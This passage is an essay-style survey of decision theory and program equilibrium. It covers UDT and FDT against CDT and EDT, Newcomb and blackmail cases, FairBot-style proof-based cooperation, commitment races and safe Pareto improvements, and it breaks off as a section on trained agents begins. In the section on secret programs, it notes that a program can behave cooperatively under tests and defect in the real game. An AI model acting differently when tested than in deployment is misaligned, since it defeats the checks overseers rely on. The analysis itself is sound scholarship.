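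One commenter tentatively says that the program should refuse to pay. Seeing how an ordinary coin landed only tells an agent which of several possible worlds it is in, and UDT doesn't change how much it values those worlds. Working out a digit of pi can show that some of the worlds were never possible, which gives the agent grounds for valuing the whole policy differently. But a system that accepted this reasoning would still want to write a program that pays, as long as it had not worked out the digit itself.

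With a faster computer, the system could calculate the digit before writing the program, and if it found that the digit was even, it would write a program that refuses. Two programmers with the same observations and the same goals can therefore want different agents because one of them has had more time to calculate. So "original information" has to cover how much someone had worked out as well as what he had seen. Another commenter on the post thinks that a logical prior is very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write. He adds that Dai is asking which decision theory Dai himself should follow, which is a different question and seems much harder. Dai's 2023 list still includes the problem of being updateless about mathematics, and Demski and a colleague were then trying to formalise it with algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements.

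### Agents that care only about themselves

So far the programmer and the agent have wanted the same things. Dai uses Bomb to show that an agent's goals can differ from its programmer's even if both would describe their goals as "what is best for the agent".

Suppose the simulation always sees a bomb, as MacAskill's case requires. If the agent's policy is to take Left, the real agent sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. So if an agent with this policy sees a bomb, it is almost certainly the simulation. If it cares about the real agent, it should take Left, because this keeps the bomb out of the real box.

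Dai considers an agent that cares only about itself, the copy now looking at the bomb. If it is simulated, its choice makes no difference to it, because the simulation ends as soon as it chooses. If it is real, taking Left will burn it to death. It therefore takes Right. The programmer wants every copy to take Left, because that policy gives the real agent the best prospects, but each copy has this selfish reason to disobey him.

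UDT cannot represent the values of a self-centred agent. Under UDT, an agent assigns utility to possible histories of the world. A self-centred agent assigns it to *centred* histories, which also mark one individual as "me". Two copies with the same self-centred values mark different individuals, so they can want different things although their programs are identical. Dai says that UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. He thinks this is a limitation if the theory is meant for human beings, who plausibly have self-centred values.

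Another commenter replied that, before opening his eyes and seeing the boxes, even a self-centred person would want to commit to taking Left, and that he takes Right only because he failed to make this useful commitment in time. Dai agreed that he would want to commit, but the person can answer that he did not, and that taking Right is now rational given what he cares about. Dai did not know how to rebut this without showing that such values are mistaken, and the other commenter accepted that taking Right would be rational for such a person.

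The commenter then proposed that the person could still adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only those copies who had made no commitment and had seen the bomb. This function applies to the history of the world without marking anyone as "me", and a person following it would choose Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but he pointed out that the person would no longer be self-centred in the original sense, because he would now care about everyone who fits a certain description. This might seem alien to him, and he could reasonably want to think about it for a long time first. He also probably could not make the change permanent without some future technology for changing his own mind.

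In the discussion of Dai's 2023 post, one researcher compares conflicts between copies to the conflicts a person has with himself over time, as when he plans to save money next month and then spends it. People may really have both kinds of conflict, but this researcher thinks a rational agent would resolve them through a kind of internal negotiation and end up with one consistent set of goals. Dai still considers the problem unsolved for humans. For an AI system, he sees no point in creating the conflict, since the programmer can define the system's goals over the history of the world without referring to "me".

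## Does success show which theory is correct?

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. A one-boxer can therefore ask a two-boxer, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument is that people use a decision theory to get more of what they want, so if the followers of one theory reliably get more than the followers of another, the first theory is probably better. Meacham, who proposed cohesive decision theory, counts such a difference as a reason to prefer the more successful theory, though not a conclusive one.

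Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, answered in 1978 that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis added in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million, because their box was already empty. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes James Joyce's version of the problem to illustrate this. On Monday a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He says that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse his offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Refusing the $1,000 now will not change your balance.

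Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. She fills the box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whatever their reasoning, and they argue that calling these people irrational assumes the point in dispute. Greene agrees that she rewards one-boxing, not irrationality. He thinks that anyone who judges acts by their causal effects should simply accept that rational people end up poorer in this case.

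The taunt also applies to EDT. Followers of EDT take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, so they too end up poor. In the smoking lesion problem, they give up a pleasure worth $1,000 without lowering their risk of cancer. Lewis objected that EDT tells people to manage the news, that is, to do what it would be good to learn they had done. *EDT and the Ostrich* accepts this objection but denies that Newcomb's problem proves it, because FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box there and don't have this fault.

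### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene wants a theory of rational choice that starts from success instead of from axioms or a definition of expected utility. He compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who vary a treatment, hold other factors fixed and see who recovers. Decision theorists can use thought experiments. They describe what an agent believes about its situation, imagine a situation where those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average result for different choices or different choosers.

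Whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better depends on what the test varies. If it varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, the contents of each agent's box stay the same, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If it varies the theory the agent follows, it has to start when the agent adopts that theory, so the forecast changes too, and one-boxers get far more money. In Greene's view, this choice of what to vary explains the dispute over Newcomb's problem better than rival definitions of expected utility do.

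He varies the theory because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can keep a person from her goals, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Among people with the same goals who are equal in these other respects, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. A follower of CDT can answer that one-boxers and two-boxers are not equal in luck, since nothing they can do when choosing affects what is in the box.

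When an agent has a programmer, it matters when the experiment starts. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed, the agent could not have influenced it by adopting a theory. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test an "agent generator" and not the agent's own rationality. A programmer is an agent generator, so if the forecast depended on the programmer's plans, the agent's million shows that the programmer designed it well. On this view, the million is no evidence that the agent chooses rationally.

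Greene requires a success-first theory to recommend taking one box in the opaque problem and smoking in the lesion problem. CDT fails the first test, and EDT fails the second. McClennen's resolute chooser fails the first if she hears about the predictor only after the forecast, because she has no earlier plan to follow. The causal version of cohesive decision theory gives an uncertain answer. If the predictor made her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, an agent that sets aside all its evidence must estimate how likely it is to be living before that moment. With an almost perfect predictor, the agent takes both boxes if its estimate is below about one in a thousand. FDT might avoid this difficulty because it does not rely on causes and dates, but Greene leaves that open. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

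### Payers and refusers

In Schwarz's Blackmail case, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy could demand money to keep quiet. If he refuses and exposes her blackmail, both suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this and blackmails him. She would probably have left him alone if she had expected him to refuse. Schwarz stipulates that her predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and that Donald will never face a similar threat again, so refusing would not deter future blackmail.

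Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case. A blackmailer has a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she always recognises people who would pay and wrongly expects payment from nine in every 10,000 people who would refuse.

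| | 10,000 payers | 10,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number blackmailed | 10,000 | 9 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Average loss in the whole group | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss among those blackmailed | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

A programmer who writes the agent's code before the blackmailer reads it compares the average results of all refusers and all payers, so he builds a refuser. But among agents that have already received the threat, a refuser loses a thousand times as much as a payer.

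The refusers' advantage also depends on the error rate. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens more than one refuser in 1,000, payers do better by both measures, and a follower of FDT pays. In one of Schwarz's versions, the blackmailer asks for only $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if she wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks CDT usually does better by that test, though he admits he cannot prove his test is the better one. A reader objected that FDT does worse only in cases that a perfect blackmailer would make impossible, but Schwarz was writing about a blackmailer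 who can make mistakes.

His test also needs a rule for when two agents face the same problem. Suppose a one-boxer and a two-boxer each face an opaque box after hearing the same accurate account of the predictor. If hearing the same account is enough to make their problems the same, one-boxers do better on average. CDT wins only if their opaque boxes must also have the same contents.

Ian Wells defends the stricter comparison in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). One-boxers can usually get $1 million and two-boxers usually cannot, so the difference in their wealth is poor evidence about how well they choose. Wells describes another problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT although both have the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that however the details of the example are filled in, followers of EDT do at least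 as well as followers of CDT with the same opportunities. Dmitri Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality* (2021), connects rationality with the wealth a person's choices create, not the wealth she ends up with. On this view, two-boxing creates the extra $1,000, but one-boxing does not create the million, which was already in the box.

### Which problems count as fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. This definition excludes problems in which a predictor rewards a way of deciding. It also excludes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays agents for what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. Levinstein and Soares likewise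 claim that followers of FDT outperform their rivals when there are accurate predictors.

Schwarz asks what an engineer should do in a world where someone punishes followers of FDT by offering them only bad options, while followers of CDT get excellent ones. The engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Defenders of FDT reply that a punisher can defeat any theory by singling out its followers. Greene also excludes such cases, arguing that if someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, their deaths would not show that the drug failed to treat flu. That seems right, but a doctor who knew about the poisoner would still prescribe something else. Likewise, the punisher gives the engineer a good reason not to build an FDT agent without showing that FDT is a bad way to choose.

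*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses symmetry to defend the restriction to fair problems. Newcomb's Revenge has a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, in which the demon fills the box only for agents that would take one box in the ordinary problem. A follower of CDT gets $1,001,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and a follower of FDT gets the reverse. If each unfair problem has the same weight as its mirror image, they cancel out and only the fair problems affect the ranking. The essay adds that FDT loses in Newcomb's Revenge only if the demon's simulation thinks it faces the ordinary problem. If the simulation knew that the demon would use its answer, it would take both boxes.

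A programmer has no reason to weight the problems equally, though equal weights may suit an abstract comparison of theories. He should weight each problem by how likely his agent is to face it, because the agent's world may contain one demon without the other.

Fairness is also hard to define exactly. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may escape. They think one should compare the FDT agent's results with those of a CDT agent that has to act differently from a copy of itself. But they know of no general way to find the matching problem for each theory, and concede that they lack a formal test of fairness.

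Schwarz questions what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control, so the problem is unfair by that standard. Schwarz can vaguely see a sense of "depends" under which FDT earns more in many of the fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. So the claim about fair problems may be true without persuading anyone who rejects FDT's account of what depends on a choice.

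### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well not have had him. So if the man follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, but if he follows CDT, he treats his own birth as settled, stays childless and has a much better life.

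Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT is not simply the theory that gives an agent the most useful disposition. The son's disposition had no effect on his father. FDT also requires the son to consider what would have happened if the theory had recommended something different to other people. A programmer who could choose the son's decision theory but no one else's, and judged it by its effects, would not choose FDT, because the son exists whichever theory he follows.

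Defenders of FDT can object that the comparison gives the follower of CDT a father who followed FDT. If each son instead has a father who shares his theory, the follower of FDT is born and is miserable, while the follower of CDT is probably never born. The comparison then depends on how to score someone who never existed. The few followers of CDT who are born do better on average than followers of FDT, but followers of FDT can do better if the average also includes people who are never born and counts that as worse than misery. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in his original case.

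### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz's proposal to build agents with pride would also protect Donald. If he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than pay her, she has no reason to threaten him, even if he follows CDT.

The same method works for a prisoner and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish prisoner who follows CDT confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total. If the clone stays silent, her silence reduces that total from ten years to two. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes much better. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation by shaping what creatures care about.

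Critics reply that changing the agent's goals changes the problem. The original case is about a prisoner who cares only about her own sentence, and learning that a kinder prisoner would stay silent does not help her. The method also needs a different adjustment for each kind of case, such as pride in blackmail cases and kindness in the clone case.

These objections matter less to a programmer, who can judge the agent by his own goals. In the blackmail case with figures, a proud agent loses $900 on average, as an FDT agent does. But pride may adapt less well to other cases. If the blackmailer wrongly threatened one refuser in 100, an agent too proud ever to pay would lose $10,000 on average, while an FDT agent would pay and lose $1,000. The programmer could correct this by making the agent's pride depend on the error rate, and the two agents would again do equally well. Their earnings could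 not show which of them decides by the correct theory, because earnings depend on what an agent does, not on its reasons for doing it.

How much such adjustments can achieve also depends on which problems the agent will face. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem is so rare that he does not design his agent for it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face problems like it often, because people can copy and predict programs more easily than brains.

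### Is there a neutral measure?

Oesterheld argues that we have no agreed way to measure which theory does better, even in a single problem. He thinks choosing a measure is probably about as hard as choosing a theory, because it is fairly easy to turn a plausible measure into a plausible theory and vice versa. The two box problems, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, illustrate this.

| Agents compared | Who does better with opaque boxes | Who does better with transparent boxes | Theory the measure matches |
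|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the same contents in box B | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | CDT |
| Those that have seen the same things | One-boxers, by $979,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000, among those that see a million | EDT |
| All those with a given policy, whatever they see | One-boxers, by $979,000 | One-boxers, by $979,010 | UDT |

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about expected utility. Each theory defines it differently, so each is the best theory by its own definition. Another commenter replies that nearly everyone agrees about which outcomes are better, since people would rather have more money and not die in a desert. But people who agree that $1,000,000 is better than $1,000 can still disagree about whether to compare the results of one choice or of a general way of choosing.

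A real experiment wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers take part in Evidential Blackmail, where the researcher's message reaches payers only if there is no scandal and refusers only if there is one. Four people in each group have a scandal. Averaged over everyone in each group, refusers lose far less. But among those who receive the message, the 996 payers lose $100 million each and the four refusers lose $150 million each. Supporters of EDT and FDT could accept all these figures and still disagree about which average matters.

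CDT's own measure can also give an uncomfortable result. In a version of the Damascus story that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, Death always predicts where the man will go unless the man pays $1 for a truly random coin and lets it choose the city. Half of those who buy the coin survive, and everyone else dies. But with Death's location held fixed, going to Damascus because of a coin toss has the same result as going there without one, except that it costs $1 more. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT would therefore decline the coin. Greene sketches a possible reply. The man's reasoning ends in a tie between the cities, so his real choice is whether to break the tie by a method that Death can predict or by one that Death cannot. If his options are described that way, CDT recommends buying the coin.

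A programmer can often do without a neutral measure of success. Once he has decided which problems his agent is likely to meet, whose results matter to him and when to start counting them, he can compare the earnings of different policies and install the best one. But this comparison doesn't explain why an agent that has already received a blackmail letter should care about the average result for all agents who refuse. And if a predictor has forecast what the programmer will write, the programmer also has to choose a measure.

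## What game do several programmers play?

The predictors in most of the earlier problems follow a fixed rule, such as filling a box whenever they forecast one-boxing. A second programmer, however, has his own goals and can choose how his agent will respond to the first programmer's agent. Game theory, the study of such situations, defines a game by its players, their available strategies, what they know when they choose, and the payoffs. Two programmers can therefore play a different game from their agents, even if the payoffs depend only on what the agents do.

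In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. When two agents choose independently, defection *dominates* cooperation: each does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only his own. Both agents then get 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

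### Programs that read each other

Suppose Anna and Boris each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The programs still choose between two acts, but Anna and Boris choose among all the programs they could write. The table gives Anna's payoff for three of these programs.

| Anna's program | Boris's always cooperates | Boris's always defects | Boris's cooperates only with an identical program |
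|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates only with an identical program | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If both submit the program in the last row, each program cooperates because the other is identical to it, so Anna and Boris get 3 each. If Anna submits anything else, Boris's program defects, and she gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same is true of Boris, so neither can gain by switching programs alone.

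*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs. A player's *threat point* is the highest payoff he can secure when all the others try to keep his payoff low, which in this prisoner's dilemma is 1. The paper proves that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when some choice of strategies, randomised or not, would produce it and it gives every player at least his threat point. To reach such payoffs, all the players submit the same program text, which assigns each of them a strategy and punishes anyone whose text differs.

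Many unequal outcomes meet this condition. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first would get 1.8 on average and the second 3.8. The first accepts this because the other program will defect if he submits anything else. Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. A programmer whose opponent always defects can't get more than 1.

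Tennenholtz uses "players" and "programmers" interchangeably, which is reasonable because his programs have nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that Anna's program could reconsider after Boris's program had read it and settled on cooperating. Defecting would then raise her payoff from 3 to 5, much as taking both boxes adds $1,000. But a program that would reconsider has different code, so Boris's program would have defected against it. A programmer who follows CDT can therefore submit the cooperative program, because his choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

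### Cooperation without identical code

This equilibrium is fragile. If Boris's code contains an extra space, or if he writes "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. Anna and Boris could agree on a text in advance, but people who write complicated programs separately are unlikely to produce identical ones.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

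It's harder to see what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this doesn't require an endless chain of proofs, though it seems to. By the theorem, if the axioms prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning uses only the definition of FairBot, and the axioms are strong enough to reproduce it. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. This works even if their programmers used different code or different programming languages. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but Critch and his co-authors showed in 2022 that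 two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Oesterheld points out that the same argument works with cooperation and defection swapped. If each of two programs defects when it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, both will defect. Programmers who want cooperation therefore have to make their programs look for proofs of cooperation.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so its programmer gets 3 when defecting would have gotten 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

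A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if both programs do this, they run each other in an endless loop and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program simply cooperate with some small probability. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies the move the opponent makes against it. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

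Suppose the small probability is 1%. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so a chain has 100 stages on average. The last program cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the real program, which also cooperates. A program that always defects gets an average of only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against Oesterheld's program, far less than the 3 it could have had. Unlike FairBot, his program occasionally loses to a defector, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the program is easy to implement and can deal with opponents whose code is hard to interpret.

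*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers whether programs of different designs would cooperate with each other, and shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's program can. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, so such a proof would lead both to cooperate. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

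### When the programs are secret

If Anna and Boris submit their programs in sealed envelopes, and neither program learns anything about the other, Boris's program will act the same way whatever Anna has written, and vice versa. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing an act, and each of them gets more by writing a program that defects.

A programmer may also reveal something about his program without revealing what it will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider two players who can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program sees. They prove that program equilibria without randomisation then have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria without randomisation. For example, if Boris's program can only test Anna's on a few inputs, she can submit one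 that cooperates in the tests and defects in the real game. Boris gains from the tests only if her program cannot distinguish them from the real game.

If Anna can publish her program before Boris writes his, she can publish one that runs his program and copies what it does. Boris then gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects, so he submits one that cooperates, and it does not need to read anything. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

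### Commitment and delegation in economics

Economists studied the advantages of choosing an agent's instructions long before most of this work on programs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some of his options, because the other side must then adapt to him. One way is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or whose incentives differ from his own, as long as the other side knows this.

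Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this idea to owners and managers in 1987. Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they produce. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns $400. If one owner publicly pays her manager partly for sales, he produces more, and the rival manager responds by producing less. Under the best contract of this kind for her, her firm makes 30 units and earns $450, while its rival makes 15 and earns $225.

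But if both owners offer such contracts, each firm makes 24 units and earns only $288, less than if neither owner could choose their manager's goals. Each owner still does better by rewarding sales whatever the other does, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the contracts were secret, a manager could not respond to a change in the rival's contract, and neither owner would gain by rewarding anything except profit.

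In 1991, Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that owners can also use observable contracts to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an owner could pay her agent a fixed bonus whenever she gets at least 3. The agent then gains nothing by defecting to raise her payoff from 3 to 5. If she instead pays the bonus only when she gets 5, the other agent can see this and has no reason to keep cooperating.

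These contracts give the agent different goals, as Schwarz does when he gives an agent pride. Tennenholtz's programs go further, because one programmer's instructions can refer directly to the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes program equilibrium as "sophisticated conditional delegation" and compares it to familiar conditional commitments. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price, for instance, removes the competitor's reason to cut prices. In a legal contract, each side commits to perform if the other does.

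### The race to commit first

A game can have many program equilibria, so programmers can want different ones. Suppose Anna publishes her program first. It cooperates 34% of the time if Boris's program always cooperates with it, and always defects if not. Boris gets 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 if his program always cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so he writes one that does. Anna then gets 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.32. Boris could have done the same to Anna if he had published first. If both publish such programs before seeing the other's, neither program meets the other's condition, so both defect and each programmer gets 1.

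The danger is greater in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each loses 9. A programmer who visibly commits his agent to daring gets 5, as long as the other programmer sees this in time to make his agent swerve. Each programmer therefore has a reason to commit quickly, before he has learned much about the other or checked his own program for mistakes, but if both commit to daring, their agents crash.

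Writing a program that reads the other one before choosing doesn't fully solve the problem. If the program swerves whenever it meets one committed to daring, it rewards people for making that commitment, but if it refuses to give way, it crashes into programs already committed to daring. In an earlier interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, because programmers can set a system's goals and change its source code. He also said that tools that create better equilibria often create more of them, which typically makes it harder to settle on one.

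### Safe Pareto improvements

Anna and Boris could agree to toss a coin to decide whose agent dares, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if Anna is sure that her agent would dare and his would swerve, she expects 5 without the agreement, and Boris may be equally sure of the opposite. Similarly, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates that whether it is better to let two people play Chicken or to give each of them $5 depends on how they would play.

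In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to change the agents' game that doesn't require the programmers to agree about this. A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played the original game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives her 0 and the first player 8, whatever he does. She would never concede for her own sake, because swerving always gives her more.

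Before play, the programmers make a binding agreement. Their agents will still choose "dare" or "swerve", but only as words on paper, and the programmers will turn each pair of words into real acts and payments.

| What the agents write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the programmers produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
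| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | The second player concedes and the first pays her 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | The second player concedes and the first pays her 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | The second player concedes and the first pays her 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change of scale does not affect which gambles an expected-utility maximiser prefers, so the agents have no reason to play differently. In the equilibrium where both randomise, for example, each dares with probability 1/6 in either game. Both dare one time in 36, but each then loses only 2 on average in the new game. A programmer who is sure his agent will win can accept the agreement because he will still get 5.

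The method relies on the assumption, stated formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. This is plausible for agents that maximise expected utility and care only about these payoffs. An agent that follows a cruder rule, such as avoiding any loss greater than 5, would swerve in the original game and might dare in the new one. A programmer who knows about the agreement in advance might also build a more aggressive agent, unless he would have built the same agent for the original game.

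Programmers can sometimes build the improvement into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how programs can do this through "renegotiation". If the programs' default choices would lead to one outcome when another would be better for both programmers, and both programs can renegotiate, they switch to the better one. Two programs that default to daring could therefore avoid a crash even if their programmers had chosen those defaults in a hurry. But both programmers would have to include compatible renegotiation procedures.

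### Predictors as players

A predictor who reads an agent's code before acting is much like a second program. In July 2026, a defender of FDT argued that some predictors turn a decision problem into a game. In the opaque Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and the agent sees no sign of the forecast before choosing, so it is as if the agent moved first and the predictor then filled the box. In the transparent version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, even if the agent never sees it. The defender argued that acting on such a counterfactual forecast makes the predictor another player.

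Players in ordinary games also act on counterfactual forecasts. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. The proposer may offer a fair share because he expects the other player would reject a small one. If she accepts the fair offer, the rejection he predicted never happens.

The same argument turns MacAskill's bomb problem into a case of extortion. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He also suffers if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked, but it loses its data on the rare occasion when he wrongly predicts that it will pay. Players in games often accept losses in some situations to follow a strategy that does well overall, so the defender thinks FDT's advice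 to take the box with the bomb should be less surprising.

This comparison makes the advice more familiar, but it doesn't show that the company should refuse after an attack. Many game theorists require a strategy to be best from every point in the game onwards, and by that standard the company should pay unless it has bound itself to refuse. The defender accepts that the word "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the whole strategy or the act in the unlucky case. The criminal also has a motive to spare companies that refuse, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no stated motive and died long ago.

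### Twins who cannot read each other

Cooperation between identical programs works differently from cooperation between two people who think alike, though the two can look similar. Levinstein and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who is in another room. The agent and her twin know the same things and rank the outcomes the same way. Neither can read the other's thoughts, and the example doesn't require that anyone programmed them.

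Twins who follow CDT defect, while those who follow EDT or FDT cooperate, for the same reasons they take one box in the opaque Newcomb problem. In the 1970s, the political scientist Steven Brams and the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles that problem.

The case for cooperation is older than any of these theories. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a version by J. V. Howard, in which two rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students must get the same answer to a sum, so each should compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and thought it required only that players know they have similar reasoning abilities. That claim is controversial, and Oesterheld notes that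 people can rarely tell how similar they are, even to a brother. This doubt does not arise with two copies of the same computer program.

When Anna departs from the equilibrium of identical programs, Boris's program reads the change and defects. A follower of CDT can accept the equilibrium because departing from it causes a response that leaves Anna worse off. When a twin defects, however, the other twin cannot detect it. The argument for cooperating is that whatever led one twin to defect would lead the other to defect too. The test for a Nash equilibrium supposes that one player departs while the other stays the same, and defenders of superrationality deny that twins should consider that possibility.

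Similarity is also neither necessary nor sufficient for programs to cooperate. FairBot cooperates with programs that work quite differently from it, while two copies of a program that always defects will both defect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes an intermediate case, in which each program receives only a measure of how similar it is to the other and can cooperate if they are similar enough. The programmers still choose how their programs respond to that measure, so a programmer who makes his program less similar may lose the other program's cooperation.

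Programmers can also be twins. Suppose Anna and Boris think exactly alike and submit their programs in sealed envelopes. Both write programs that defect if they follow CDT, and programs that cooperate if they follow EDT or FDT, because each then treats the other's choice as matching their own. They would make the same choices if they played the game themselves, so writing programs that nobody can read gives them no advantage under any of these theories.

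## What changes when an agent is trained?

Developers of modern AI systems seldom write the rule a system uses to make decisions. They choose a training set-up, which includes the tasks, the rewards and the learning method. Training then selects a policy, and the trained agent may reason at run time in steps that nobody wrote. A developer who follows CDT and expects predictors to study his finished agent wants a one-boxer, just as he would if he wrote the code by hand. But a standard training method can give him a two-boxer. Even if he gets a one-boxer, it may take one box for reasons that have little to do with any decision theory.

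### Scoring acts and scoring policies

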